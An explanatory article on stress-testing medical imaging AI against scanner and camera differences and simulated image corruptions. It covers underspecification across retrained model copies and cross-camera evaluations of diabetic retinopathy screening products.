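# Testing medical image models on new devices and on simulated image faults

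## How medical images are made and what a stress test checks

Software that reads medical images helps clinicians look for tumours on mammograms, grade eye disease on retinal photographs and measure the heart on MRI scans. Most of it now uses neural networks, which are programs that learn their task from thousands or millions of labelled images. Developers usually judge a network on an in-distribution test set, made up of images held back from the same sources as the training images. But the hospital that buys the product may own a different scanner, run different software on it or position its patients differently. A change between training and use in how images are produced is called acquisition shift, and it can make a network perform badly even if it scored very well on the in-distribution test set.

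In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) ran a commercial AI product on 22,673 examinations from a breast screening programme in the Swiss canton of St. Gallen, which used machines from three manufacturers. The product scores each examination from 0 to 100, and the researchers counted a score of 23 or more as suspicious. At that threshold, it flagged 67 of 74 cancers on the Siemens machines and 19 of 21 on the GE machines (90.5% for each), but 23 of 35 on the Philips machines (65.7%). The programme's radiologists had found 33 of those 35 cancers without the software.

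The comparison favours the radiologists somewhat, since most cancers were counted because a radiologist had found them. Thirty-five is also a small number, and Blum and colleagues describe the Philips shortfall as not statistically significant. The difference in scores is harder to dismiss. The median was 3 on Philips images, 10 on Siemens and 8 on GE, and a gap remained after the researchers adjusted for age, breast density and family history. According to an executive of iCAD, the company behind the product, the training images came mostly from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines. The product's licence covered all three machines in the programme, and at first nobody there knew that the scores differed.

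### From the patient to the model

In *Causality matters in medical imaging*, Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019) treat an image, X, as an imperfect measurement of the patient's real anatomy, Z. In their notation, acquisition shift is a change in P(X|Z), the probability of getting a particular image from a particular anatomy, so the same anatomy produces a different image.

A medical image can change at several points before it reaches the model. A sensor (an X-ray detector, a radio coil, a camera chip) picks up a signal. The operator or a preset protocol sets the dose, exposure or timing. The vendor's software then turns the raw signal into an image a person can read, and an archive stores it, often after compression.

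A mammography machine first produces a "For Processing" image, then derives a "For Presentation" image from it, with less noise, sharper edges and contrast suited to the human eye. Mackenzie, Loveland and van Engen (2025), in *Survey of image processing settings used for mammography systems*, note that virtually all mammography AI is trained on "For Presentation" images, because few departments archive the other kind. They surveyed 497 machines in the United Kingdom and found two to seven software versions and three to ten processing settings for each of the seven machine models. Seven Fujifilm machines had five different set-ups, and one centre seemed to use processing that no other site did. The images in a dataset can therefore look quite different even if they all come from one vendor's machines. The paper also cites earlier evidence that processing changes too slight for a reader to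 notice can alter the AI's output.

In ultrasound, researchers have begun to study the effect of display processing on its own. *Does Vendor Image Processing Matter?* (2026) trains a model to turn a heart scanner's native scan lines into images that look like the GE display. Compression is easier to overlook. In *Z-Stack Scanning can Improve AI Detection of Mitosis* (2025), a pathology study, the vendors' software exported slide scans with JPEG compression at 90% quality. JPEG saves space by discarding fine detail that people rarely miss, but a network may rely on some of it.

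CT leaves less room for variation than other types of medical image because its numbers follow a standard scale. ICRPaedia's *Hounsfield unit* gives the formula as HU = 1000 × (μ − μw) / μw, where μ measures how strongly a material weakens the X-ray beam and μw is the same quantity for water. Water has a value of 0, air has a value of −1000, and tissue that weakens the beam 5% more than water has a value of 50. However, Hounsfield values still depend on the energy of the beam, and the small network in *Name that manufacturer* (2020) easily learned to tell which of two manufacturers' scanners had produced a head CT scan, probably from the scan's noise and texture.

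MRI has no such scale. *Intensity standardization methods in magnetic resonance imaging of head and neck cancer* explains that the brightness of a point in an ordinary MRI scan depends on both the tissue and the hardware settings, so the number has no fixed physical meaning. Even on one scanner, the same slice of anatomy in two patients can have totally different values. In *The Impact of Scanner Domain Shift on Deep Learning Performance*, Guo, Lu and colleagues (2024) list the echo time, the repetition time and the flip angle, three settings of the scanner's radio pulses that each change the contrast between tissues. Rescaling each image to a common average and spread helps only partly. The study rescaled all its images and still measured larger average losses between manufacturers in MRI than in CT.

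Plain X-ray images vary with the energy, dose and angle of the beam. *Learning to Harmonize Cross-vendor X-ray Images by Non-linear Image Dynamics Correction* (2025) traces part of the problem with images from different vendors to exposure, and correcting for it improved results on three scanners not used in training. Retinal and skin images are closer to everyday photography. Retinal cameras differ in field of view, flash and colour, and a small pupil or a cloudy lens in the eye darkens the picture with any camera. A skin image may come from a dermatoscope, a lighted magnifier that the clinician holds against the skin, or from a phone in whatever light the room has.

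### Two test designs

A stress test checks a model on data chosen to expose a particular weakness that the ordinary test set does not show. To test for acquisition shift, testers commonly either apply a known transformation to existing images or change the instrument that collects the images. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) classifies both designs as shifted performance evaluations.

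In a held-out device test, developers keep all labelled images from one scanner, camera or vendor out of training and use them only to measure performance. De Fauw, Ledsam and colleagues (2018), in *Clinically applicable deep learning for diagnosis and referral in retinal disease*, did this with OCT, a three-dimensional scan of the retina by near-infrared light. Their system made the wrong referral for 5.5% of 997 patients scanned on the Topcon device used in training. The error rate was 46.6% for 116 patients scanned on a Heidelberg device, which the team had picked partly because its scans look very different. After the team added 152 hand-outlined Heidelberg scans to the training data and retrained the part of the system that maps the tissues, the rate fell to 3.4%, but the Heidelberg device no longer counted as held out. On a third vendor's device, with only 61 scans, the original system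 was wrong in 16.4% of cases.

A model can still work well on a new device. In *Validation of Deep Learning–Based Automatic Retinal Layer Segmentation Algorithms*, networks trained on 25,728 OCT slices traced the layers of the retina well on a device missing from their training data.

The other design needs no new device. The tester applies a synthetic corruption, such as blur, noise, a contrast change or compression, to ordinary test images and keeps the original labels. Most benchmarks offer each corruption at preset strengths, called severity levels, usually from 1 to 5. Because the patient, hospital and label stay fixed, any change in the score comes from the corruption, whose strength is known. However, synthetic corruptions can be unrealistic. A real drop in X-ray dose adds noise before the vendor's software smooths and sharpens the image, whereas a benchmark usually adds noise to the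 finished image, so the two may look different. Strong blur can also erase a small lesion, and the model is then scored against a label for a lesion the image no longer shows.

### What else changes with the device

A held-out device test has the opposite problem, because the shift is real but usually occurs alongside others. A new scanner is usually in another hospital, with different patients and different experts labelling the images. Castro and colleagues distinguish population shift, a change in who the patients are; prevalence shift, a change in how common the disease is; and annotation shift, a change in how experts label the same image. Any of these can lower a model's score and be mistaken for an effect of the scanner.

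Differences between devices can be completely mixed up with differences between patients. In the training data for *CNN-Based Device-Agnostic Feature Extraction From ONH OCT Scans*, everyone scanned on one make of device lived in Ghana and had African ancestry, and everyone scanned on the other two makes had European ancestry, so the effects of device and ancestry can't be separated. Inconsistent labelling between sites can also affect results. For *A deep learning model for automated identification of age-related macular degeneration atrophy*, graders from one hospital re-read 200 scans that graders at another had already labelled. Their agreement had a kappa of 0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give. The paper gives this inconsistency as a plausible reason for part of the model's drop in performance at the second site. In *Domain Shift in Echocardiography* (2026),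 a study of heart ultrasound, much of the apparent difference between vendors was associated with the dataset the images came from.

Paired images remove most of this confounding. They show the same patient, lesion or slide on two devices or under two conditions, so the anatomy, disease and true diagnosis are the same in both images. Such images are easy to make in pathology because a glass slide doesn't move and can be scanned on any number of scanners. *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive* (2025) used 323 specimens, each scanned on six scanners. Laboratory tests had already shown whether each specimen carried a mutation in EGFR, a gene that matters in lung cancer, so the study could measure both a model's accuracy and its consistency across scanners.

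Living patients are harder to image on several devices. *A multi-site, multi-modal travelling-heads resource for brain MRI harmonisation* describes 20 volunteers who were each scanned on six MRI scanners, nine of whom had five further scans on a single scanner. The repeat scans show how much images vary on the same device, a baseline that most device comparisons lack. Because the volunteers were healthy, the dataset cannot be used to test whether a model would miss disease.

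Paired images can also reveal changes that averages hide. *Comparing the Output of an Artificial Intelligence Algorithm in Detecting Radiological Signs* pairs digital chest X-rays with smartphone photographs of the same films. The AI gave the same answer about signs of tuberculosis for 90.5% of the pairs. In the other 9.5%, changes from yes to no roughly balanced changes from no to yes, so the AI was not significantly more likely to give either answer on the photographs.

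### How to read the scores

Five measures are common in this field, and two of them, AUC and the operating threshold, can be explained with five invented patients. Suppose a model gives two diseased patients scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three healthy patients scores of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

AUC is the probability that a random diseased patient scores higher than a random healthy one. The diseased patient scores higher in five of the six such pairs here, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Random scoring would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ordering would give 1.

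The operating threshold is the score above which the system refers or recalls a patient. At a threshold of 0.35, the model refers both diseased patients and one healthy one. If a new camera halves every score, the order of the patients is the same and the AUC is still 0.83, but the second diseased patient now scores 0.2 and is not referred. Something like this happened in St. Gallen, where the best threshold was 16 for the Philips machines and 37 for the Siemens machines. Lowering the threshold for Philips raised detection on those machines from 65.7% to 77.1%, still well below the product's results on the other two makes. A correction that works for one product may not work for another. In *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography*, applying a threshold set on GE images to Philips images raised the false positives of three AI systems by between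 63% and 442%, although the women screened were similar. In that study, unlike in St. Gallen, the Philips images apparently received the higher scores.

Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If a model predicts a 20% risk of disease for each of 100 patients and 20 of them have it, the model is well calibrated for that group. If 40 have it, the model understates the risk by half, even if it ranks all patients correctly by risk.

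The usual measure for models that draw outlines is the Dice score, which is twice the area shared by the model's outline and the expert's, divided by the sum of the two areas. If the outlines enclose 100 and 140 pixels and share 90, the score is (2 × 90) / (100 + 140), or 0.75.

Spearman rank correlation compares two orderings, such as the rankings of models on two tests. It equals 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of models and d is how many places each one moves. If the top two of four models swap places and the other two stay where they are, the sum of d² is 2 and the correlation is 0.8. A complete reversal gives −1.

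### Models that look equal

A lower average score is the familiar kind of stress test failure. D'Amour and colleagues describe another, underspecification, in which one training procedure can produce many models that score equally well on ordinary tests but behave differently elsewhere. Their simplest example is an epidemic. Early in an outbreak, researchers can estimate only the growth rate from case counts. The growth rate is the transmission rate minus 1/D, where D is the number of days a person stays infectious. A transmission rate of 0.5 with five infectious days gives a growth rate of 0.3, as does a transmission rate of 0.4 with ten. Such pairs fit the early data equally well but can lead to predicted peaks that differ by orders of magnitude.

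A large network has far more freedom to fit the same data in different ways, and the random seed, an arbitrary number that sets its starting values, can determine which solution training produces. To look for this effect, researchers compare retrained copies, which are models trained with the same procedure and data but different seeds. If the copies all lose the same amount on a new device, the device is hard for that kind of model. If they score alike on the ordinary test but vary widely on the new device, as a set of retinal models did on an unfamiliar camera, researchers could not have used the ordinary score to tell which copies were safe to use there.

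A hospital choosing a model therefore needs to know whether failure under simulated faults predicts failure on real devices, since simulating faults costs almost nothing and labelled images from a new scanner are expensive. It also needs to know whether either kind of test can distinguish between models that score equally well on ordinary data.

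## Ten identically trained retinal models and one new camera

Much of the interest in retrained copies in medical imaging goes back to an experiment with retinal photographs. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten networks to detect diabetic retinopathy, retinal damage caused by diabetes. All ten had the same design, settings and training images, which came from four types of camera. They differed only in their random start at fine-tuning, the stage at which a network already trained on other pictures learns a specific task. The researchers then tested the ten models on images from a fifth type of camera that was not used in training.

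The ten models had similar AUCs on the standard test set of 3,712 images, but their AUCs varied more on 287 images from the fifth camera. The difference between the two spreads was 2.47 times its standard error (z = 2.47). If the spreads were equal, chance would produce a difference at least that large in that direction about seven times in a thousand (one-sided p = 0.007). The researchers also compared the calibration of two of the models, which matched on cameras 1 to 4 but differed on camera 5. On that camera, the same predicted risk corresponded to different actual risks depending on which model produced it.

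These were research models. *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning* (D'Amour and Heller, 2021) describes the training procedure as a precursor to a medical application and says it was validated only on randomly held-back data. A medical product would normally undergo more testing before clinical use.

### How much of the spread is noise?

Small test sets give noisy scores. The error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of images, so with independent samples the error would be about 3.6 times larger on camera 5 than on the standard test set (√(3,712/287)). The wider spread might therefore come from having fewer images rather than from the camera.

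However, all ten models scored the same 287 images. If those images happened to include many hard cases, all ten AUCs would fall together and the gaps between them would hardly change. Comparing the models on the same images therefore removes the sampling error they share.

It doesn't remove the part that is specific to each model. Suppose ten equally good models give the right answer on 90% of images and each independently has a 50% chance of being right on each of the rest. Their accuracies would have a standard deviation of 0.26 percentage points on 3,712 images and 0.93 points on 287 images. The ratio is 3.6 again, although no model is better than any other on either set.

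Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, measured this kind of noise by training one network 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs. The highest- and lowest-scoring copies differed by 1.4 points on the test set. Jordan then split the test images into two halves of 5,000. The quarter of the copies that did best on the first half beat the average on the second half by only 0.02 points, so almost all of the apparent difference in quality was luck. Jordan also proves that the variance between copies on a finite test set is, on average, larger than the true variance between them.

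D'Amour and colleagues tried to deal with the small sample with a jackknife. This method leaves out one item at a time, recalculates the result and estimates a standard error from how much the result changes. The standard error shows how precisely each spread was measured, and an imprecise spread counts for less in the comparison. They do not specify whether they left out images or models.

In either case, the jackknife standard error does not subtract the extra spread that a small test set creates. The z-test checks whether the two spreads are equal, but even ten equally good models would be expected to spread more widely on 287 images than on 3,712. If they disagreed at random, as in the coin-toss example, a comparison of this kind would typically give a z between 2 and 3, and the reported z is 2.47. The camera may still have had an effect, but the p-value overstates the evidence for it.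 A more direct check would be to repeatedly draw 287 random images from the familiar cameras and count how often the ten models spread as widely as they did on camera 5.

There is still some reason to expect a real effect. Jordan found that copies are nearly equal in quality, with two exceptions. One was test data that had shifted away from the training data, where there were real differences between the copies.

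### What one camera and ten models can establish

Ten copies give only a rough estimate of how much copies vary. If their scores follow a bell curve, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation runs from about 0.7 to 1.8 times the measured one. The calibration result comes from one of 45 possible pairs of models, so it shows that two copies can disagree on a new camera, but not how often. It is also noisy, because dividing the 287 images evenly into ten bands of predicted risk would leave only about 29 in each.

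A single camera is an even weaker basis for generalizing. In the experiments of Guo and colleagues, a change of scanner lowered performance in 11 of 14 settings but not in the other three. Nobody can tell from camera 5 whether a sixth camera would make the copies differ more, less or not at all. Also, if the people photographed with camera 5 had more borderline disease, the copies would disagree more often even with a familiar camera.

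The retinal experiment is therefore best treated as a warning, because it can't show how large the problem is or how many devices it affects. A second experiment in the same paper had plenty of images and provides stronger evidence that identically trained models diverge.

### Fifty networks and corrupted photographs

D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a widely used image network, to classify everyday photographs from the ImageNet benchmark. Again, only the random seed differed. The copies had almost identical accuracy on the ordinary test, at 75.9% with a standard deviation of 0.11 points. The researchers then tested them on ImageNet-C, which applies corruptions such as blur and pixelation to the same test photographs.

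On strongly pixelated images the standard deviation was 2.4 points, about 22 times as large as on clean images. With 50 copies, that would typically put around 11 points between the best and the worst, compared with half a point on clean images. Sampling noise cannot explain this spread. The ImageNet test set has 50,000 photographs, so even if each copy had an independent 50% chance of classifying each photograph correctly, the standard deviation would be only 0.22 points.

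A copy's accuracy on clean images barely predicted its accuracy on corrupted ones. Its accuracy on one type of corruption also barely predicted its accuracy on another, so no copy was robust in general. Much more training data did not remove the pattern. D'Amour and Heller report similar variation in BiT-L, a larger model pretrained on 300 million images, when only the fine-tuning seed changed, as in the retinal experiment.

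Models that agree closely on clean images can still differ in accuracy on other images. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) analyses a simple case that helps explain why. In it, a model separates two classes by adding up features, each of which carries some signal and some natural variation. Accuracy on ordinary data depends on the ratio of signal to variation. In an invented example, two models each rely on one feature. The first model's feature has a signal of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and the second's has a signal of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.05. Both ratios are 2, so both models are right 97.7% of the time.

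Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to both features lowers the first ratio to 1.41 and the first model's accuracy to 92%. The second ratio falls to 0.2 and the second model's accuracy to 58%, not much better than guessing. The second model relied on a faint but very regular pattern, which worked well until the noise disrupted it.

The analysis also predicts that identically trained models should have similar accuracy on noisy images if the noise has the same structure as the natural variation in the images. When Miller and colleagues tested noise of this kind on CIFAR-10, accuracy on clean images explained 93% of the differences between models on noisy ones (after a standard rescaling of both). With plain noise, it explained 44%. How well clean accuracy predicts noisy accuracy therefore depends on the kind of corruption as well as its strength.

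### Objections and later evidence

Overall, though, Miller and colleagues found that models behave predictably. They trained more than 3,000 and compared accuracy on familiar data with accuracy on new data. For several pairs of datasets, the results fell almost exactly on a line, so models that scored better on the familiar data reliably scored better on the new data. This is compatible with D'Amour and colleagues' findings because the two studies compared different sets of models. Miller's models ranged from very poor to very good, which makes a trend easy to see. Retrained copies all sit at roughly the same point along the line, so what matters is how far they scatter above and below it.

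In an appendix replying to the earlier paper, Miller and colleagues accept the retinal experiment as evidence of underspecification and call the evidence from computer vision as a whole "nuanced". They are less convinced by a companion experiment on skin photographs, in which D'Amour and colleagues tested whether copies varied more within groups of patients with particular skin types. The four tests gave p-values of 0.54, 0.42, 0.29 and 0.03, with no correction for multiple testing. Four tests would produce at least one p-value as low as 0.03 by chance about 11% of the time.

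Miller and colleagues report a more extreme medical example from Camelyon17, a collection of breast cancer tissue images from several hospitals, which differ mainly in how they stain and scan their slides. Among models with 95% accuracy at the familiar hospitals, accuracy at a new hospital ranged from about 50%, which is chance, to 95%. These models differed in design as well as seed, and the range stayed wide when the researchers averaged ten training runs of each design, so seeds alone do not account for it. The researchers also suspect that the test set is effectively small, like camera 5's, because many of its images come from the same slides and resemble each other. When they made test images artificially similar in a separate experiment, the variation between models grew.

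The results in *WILDS* (2020), the benchmark collection that supplied this version of Camelyon17, are less worrying. After leaving out two datasets whose new-data scores came from small subgroups, *WILDS* reports an average standard deviation of 2.6 points on new data and 2.0 on familiar data. It suggests that copies may have scored similarly because each dataset has several sources of training data, plus a separate set of shifted data for choosing a model. That may well help, but it doesn't guarantee similar scores, since the retinal models had also trained on four types of camera. An average over very different datasets can also hide one on which the copies' scores vary widely.

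Radiologists took up the idea quickly. Eche, Schwartz and colleagues (2021), in *Toward Generalizability in the Deployment of Artificial Intelligence in Radiology*, distinguished underspecification from overfitting, in which a model follows the quirks of its training images too closely. Overfitting usually produces a poor score on held-back images, whereas underspecification does not. They proposed that radiology adopt stress tests, as the car industry adopted crash tests, either by altering images or by dividing the test data into subgroups. They did not repeat the experiment. A later review, *Harnessing artificial intelligence for enhanced veterinary diagnostics*, notes that there is still no consensus on what a stress test should include.

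More recent work has mostly measured variation between seeds without a change of device. Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025), in *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, collected published figures for medical tasks such as outlining the prostate and detecting pancreatic cancer. The standard deviations between seeds ran from 0.002 to 0.024 on a scale of 0 to 1. The researchers then asked what a typical value of 0.01 would do to claims that one model beats another. They add the seed variance of both models to the usual sampling variance:

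SE² = SE_AB² + δ_A² + δ_B²

Here SE_AB is the ordinary standard error of the difference between models A and B, and each δ is the standard deviation between seeds. If both δ values are 0.01, the total standard error cannot fall below 0.014, however many images the test set has. A lead of one percentage point is then weak evidence of a real difference, and the simulations suggest that a convincing lead has to exceed three points. That threshold may be too strict. The published figures came from test sets of 16 to 188 images, so by Jordan's argument some of the variation is noise that a larger test set would remove, and Sanchez and colleagues also expect it to shrink.

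Two studies from November 2026 come closer to the original question but don't answer it. *Beyond Attention Maps* (2026) tested three copies of a model that answers questions about liver CT scans, each with a different seed. Accuracy fell from 66.5% on internal data to 52.2% on external data, with similar drops in all three copies. The standard deviation between copies rose only from 0.35 to 0.47 points, but three copies are too few to estimate it well, and the true value could be anywhere from half to six times the measured one. The external data may also differ from the internal data in more than the scanner.

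*Data-Quality-Aware Fundus Classification with Anatomy-Guided Glaucoma Assessment and Cross-Dataset Evaluation* (2026) was unusually careful about seeds in its tests on 656 internal images. It set a rule in advance that a new way of combining models would count as an improvement only if it beat simple voting with all three seeds, and by more than the usual variation between them. Neither of the two candidates passed. But the paper used only one seed for every external dataset, so it could not show whether copies trained with different seeds diverged on unfamiliar images.

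The idea has therefore spread more widely than the experiment. A convincing repeat would need dozens of copies of the model, several held-out devices, and either thousands of labelled images from each device or paired images.

### What a developer can do

The simplest response is to train several copies and keep the one that works best on the new device, but the ordinary test set can't identify it. Jordan's lucky copies were no better than average on fresh images from the same source, and *Predicting Is Not Understanding* (Teney et al., 2022) concludes that scores on familiar data cannot select a model for new data without further assumptions. The developer needs labelled images from the new device, enough to choose a copy on one set and confirm the choice on another, without the result being down to luck. Even then, the chosen copy may do badly on the next device. Using corrupted images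 would take less work, if the copy that did best on them also did best on the new device.

Averaging the outputs of several copies makes the result depend less on any one seed. In the figures that Sanchez and colleagues collected, averaging cut the standard deviation from 0.024 to 0.005 in one lymph node task and from 0.022 to 0.012 for pancreatic cancer. Averaging mainly improves consistency. When D'Amour and colleagues averaged all 50 of their photograph models, the combination never beat the best single copy on pixelated images. Averaging also takes more computing for every patient, and it cannot correct an error that all the copies share, which seems to have happened on the liver scans.

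Disagreement between copies can be useful. *Uncertain but Useful* (2025) retrained FastSurfer, a program that outlines regions of the brain on MRI, with different seeds. The copies disagreed most in the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. The researchers used the varied outlines as extra training data for a model that estimates a person's age from a brain scan, and this worked about as well as standard methods of generating artificial data.

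The third option is to change the training so that it produces fewer bad solutions. D'Amour and Heller suggest data augmentation, pretraining on other images and building in knowledge of cause and effect. The tissue images of Miller and colleagues give a partial test of the first two. Strong augmentation greatly reduced the variation at the new hospital without eliminating it. Pretraining on everyday photographs did not make the scores there more predictable.

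Teney and colleagues go further by forcing copies of a model to rely on different features, most of which standard training misses. The number of such copies they can train indicates how underspecified a task is, and combining the best features improved results on shifted data. For retinal images, Monedero, Westhaeusser and Yaghoubi (2024) added information about the camera and trained their model to find features that stay the same across sources. It performed about as well as leading methods on three datasets it had not seen. A good average for one model doesn't show whether a second training run would have done as well.

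Models still need to be monitored after release. *Artificial Intelligence in PET* (2021), an industry view of AI for PET, a scan that tracks a radioactive tracer in the body, says that developers can hardly tell in advance which copies of a model will work in a new setting. It recommends testing on varied real-world data, which it expects to reduce the problem but not solve it. It also recommends closer monitoring after release than older kinds of software needed.

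## Diabetic retinopathy screening products on different cameras

D'Amour and colleagues tested research models, but clinics in several countries already use commercial AI products to screen people with diabetes for retinopathy. A nurse or technician photographs each retina, and the software reports whether the patient has referable disease, meaning disease serious enough to need a specialist (usually moderate retinopathy or worse). Studies of these products measure sensitivity, the percentage of patients with referable disease whom the product flags, and specificity, the percentage of other patients whom it clears.

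### How cameras hide and imitate lesions

In mild retinopathy, the only visible damage is microaneurysms, tiny bulges in the smallest blood vessels. They look like red dots on an orange-red background, and a camera can fail to capture them for several reasons.

Tabletop cameras stand on a base with a rest for the patient's head, and most photograph about 45° of the retina. Handheld cameras are cheaper and easier to carry, but the operator has to hold them steady. Smartphone systems fit a lens to a phone and use its built-in sensor. *Telemedicine screening of retinal diseases with a handheld portable non-mydriatic fundus camera* lists portable models with fields of view from 30° to 60°. Because area grows roughly with the square of the angle, a 30° camera shows less than half as much retina as a 45° one, and software cannot find lesions outside the picture.

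Resolution matters because a microaneurysm may cover only a few pixels, but a high pixel count doesn't guarantee a sharp image. *Two Handheld Retinograph Devices Evaluated by Ophthalmologists and an Artificial Intelligence Algorithm* (Romero-Aroca, Fontoba-Poveda and colleagues, 2024) compared a 28.4-megapixel smartphone camera with two 5-megapixel devices, one handheld and one tabletop. The smartphone produced far more unusable images than either of the others, mainly because operators struggled to focus it. Sensor size also matters. *Imaging Modalities Employed in Diabetic Retinopathy Screening* describes a handheld prototype that lost detail or gained noise when its builders attached consumer cameras with smaller sensors.

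Low contrast makes a red dot blend into the background, and reflections can cover it completely. *A Novel Device for Smartphone-Based Fundus Imaging and Documentation in Clinical Practice* reported that reflections blocked more than half of the field in its worst category of smartphone images. Many patients also need drops to widen the pupil. Romero-Aroca and colleagues had to use drops for every patient when taking images with the smartphone, for 73% with the handheld camera and for 71% with the tabletop camera.

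Handheld cameras also differ from one another. Of the three handheld models in *Diagnostic accuracy of handheld fundus photography*, the Pictor Plus took the clearest images. The Peek Retina, a simple smartphone attachment, took the least clear images and had lower sensitivity. Its view was so narrow that operators had to sweep across the centre of the retina several times. However, *Feasibility and clinical utility of handheld fundus cameras for retinal imaging* reports that two handheld models took images about as good as those from a tabletop camera.

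A camera can also create marks that look like lesions. In *Cross-Camera External Validation for Artificial Intelligence Software in Diagnosis of Diabetic Retinopathy*, Tsai, Hsieh and colleagues (2022) tested VeriSee DR, a Taiwanese product fine-tuned on images from one Canon model, on three other lines of tabletop camera. For referable disease, specificity was between 89% and 94%, similar to or better than on the Canon. For any retinopathy, including mild cases, it was only 57% to 74%, mostly because the software reported mild disease in healthy eyes. Tsai and colleagues suspect that it mistook small camera artifacts for microaneurysms, but they did not test this directly. The results for referable disease may be somewhat inflated, because an ophthalmologist had removed the poor images beforehand. One of the team's affiliations is Acer Medical, part of the group that makes the product.

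### Comparing many products on one set of images

*Comparison of 21 artificial intelligence algorithms in automated diabetic retinopathy screening* (Kubin, Huhtinen and colleagues, 2024) tested 21 products on the same images of 156 patients in Finland, taken with the Optomed Aurora, a handheld camera with a 50° field of view. Agreement with the specialists who graded the images ranged from 49.4% to 92.3%, sensitivity from 13.3% to 96.7%, and specificity from 20% to 100%. Most products returned a result for nearly every patient, but one rejected the images of 28.2% of patients as too poor to grade.

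Differences this large cannot all come from the small sample, but they can't be attributed to the camera either, because Kubin and colleagues used only one. A product that did badly on the Aurora might do just as badly on a tabletop model. Each vendor had also set its own cutoff, or operating threshold, for referable disease, so a product with low sensitivity may still have ranked the patients well. The products returned only a category, without the underlying score, so it is impossible to tell how much of the spread came from the cutoffs.

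The five best products had an average sensitivity of 84.3% and specificity of 91.3%. Kubin and colleagues take this as a sign that reliable products exist. That is plausible, but they picked the five by their results on the same 156 patients, so some may have scored well by chance. One author also works for Optomed, the camera's maker, and the vendors took part on condition that nobody would link them to their results, so a hospital can't use the ranking to choose a product.

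A comparison in Tanzania did name the four products it tested. Researchers ran them on 2,068 photographs of 689 patients, 379 of whom had referable disease, according to the International Centre for Eye Health's *Comparing AI Models for Diabetic Retinopathy Detection* (2026). The last two columns of the table below convert the percentages into approximate numbers of patients.

| Product | Sensitivity | Specificity | Missed, of 379 with referable disease | Wrongly flagged, of 310 without |
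|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medios AI/Remidio | 93.7% | 70.3% | 24 | 92 |
| SELENA+ | 91.8% | 72.9% | 31 | 84 |
| MONA | 89.5% | 76.8% | 40 | 72 |
| Ophtai | 83.9% | 79.0% | 61 | 65 |

Going down the table, the products missed more patients and raised fewer false alarms, so the vendors may differ mainly in where they set their cutoffs. When the researchers excluded images that human graders had found ungradable, the sensitivity of all four products rose to between 91.2% and 96.6%. Three products found all 93 patients with proliferative retinopathy, the most advanced stage, and SELENA+ missed one.

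The researchers started with 26 systems, but some did not meet the study's criteria and several developers declined or did not reply. If developers who expected poor results were less likely to take part, the four systems tested are better than the market as a whole. The products also support different cameras, so a clinic can't assume these figures apply to its own camera.

Glance's *Study demonstrates accuracy of new platform for comparing AI-based DR screening systems* (2026) reports a larger comparison in London, in which eight products had sensitivities between 83.7% and 98.7%. They wrongly flagged between 4.3% and 61.4% of patients with no visible retinopathy. For a single product, the false alarm rate differed by up to 44 percentage points between groups of patients. If a product performs differently at two clinics with different cameras, the difference could therefore come entirely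 from their patients.

### Photographing the same eyes twice

In *Enhancing AI-based diabetic retinopathy diagnosis through universal cross-camera image adaptation*, Joseph, Chen and colleagues (2025) photographed 367 patients in southern India with the portable Optain Resolve and the tabletop Topcon NW400, one straight after the other. They trained a network on more than 200,000 images from desktop cameras and tested it on 555 pairs of images that were gradable on both devices. It was correct for 75.9% of the portable images (95% interval 72.3% to 79.4%) and 77.8% of the tabletop ones (74.4% to 81.3%).

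The difference is about 11 images, and the intervals overlap heavily. However, comparing separate intervals loses much of the benefit of photographing each eye with both cameras. Counting the eyes that the network got right on only one camera is more informative. If it got 11 eyes right only on the Topcon and none only on the Optain, that would be strong evidence of a camera effect. If the counts were 50 and 39, the difference would be the same but could easily be due to chance.

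Joseph and colleagues then tried style adaptation, which redraws images from different cameras in one standard style. They trained their network, SCR-Net, on about 20,000 images from desktop cameras. It extracts fine detail, such as the edges of blood vessels, then rebuilds the image with standard colour and lighting while trying to preserve that detail. Unlike many earlier methods, it needs no training images from the new camera.

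When the researchers trained and tested the diagnostic network only on redrawn images, accuracy on the portable camera fell to 69.7%, while accuracy on the tabletop camera hardly changed. They think this happened because the training images had become too uniform. When they trained on a mixture of original and redrawn images and tested on redrawn ones, accuracy was 79.2% on the portable camera and 79.1% on the tabletop one. Most of the improvement on the portable camera came from fewer false alarms in healthy eyes.

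The second scheme is promising, but the evidence for it is thin. The gain on the portable camera is about 18 images, and its interval overlaps with the original result. The researchers also tried several training set-ups to improve results on that camera, so the best one needs a test on new patients. Mixed training may have helped simply because it gave the network more varied images, as ordinary data augmentation does. Redrawing could also remove a microaneurysm or add a false one. Joseph and colleagues report high similarity between the original and redrawn images, but a change of a few pixels would barely affect a similarity score for a whole image. At least one of the researchers is affiliated with Optain Health, which makes the portable camera.

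Romero-Aroca and colleagues tested their own algorithm, MIRA, in a larger paired study in Spain. They photographed both eyes of 2,130 patients with the VistaView smartphone camera, the handheld Aurora and the tabletop Triton. MIRA found mild disease in 146 smartphone images, about a third fewer than the 218 from the Aurora and 220 from the Triton. (One sentence in the paper gives 102 for the smartphone, but that is the number of moderate cases.)

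However, MIRA rejected 32.0% of the smartphone images as ungradable, compared with 8.0% from the Aurora and 0.9% from the Triton. It found mild disease in about 5.2% of the Triton images it could grade. At the same rate, the 2,898 gradable smartphone images would contain about 151 mild cases, close to the 146 that MIRA found. The rejected images could therefore explain nearly all of the shortfall in mild cases. This estimate is rough because the categories in the paper's tables do not add up to the number of images taken. Severe disease was easier to see, and MIRA flagged it in 36 images from each device.

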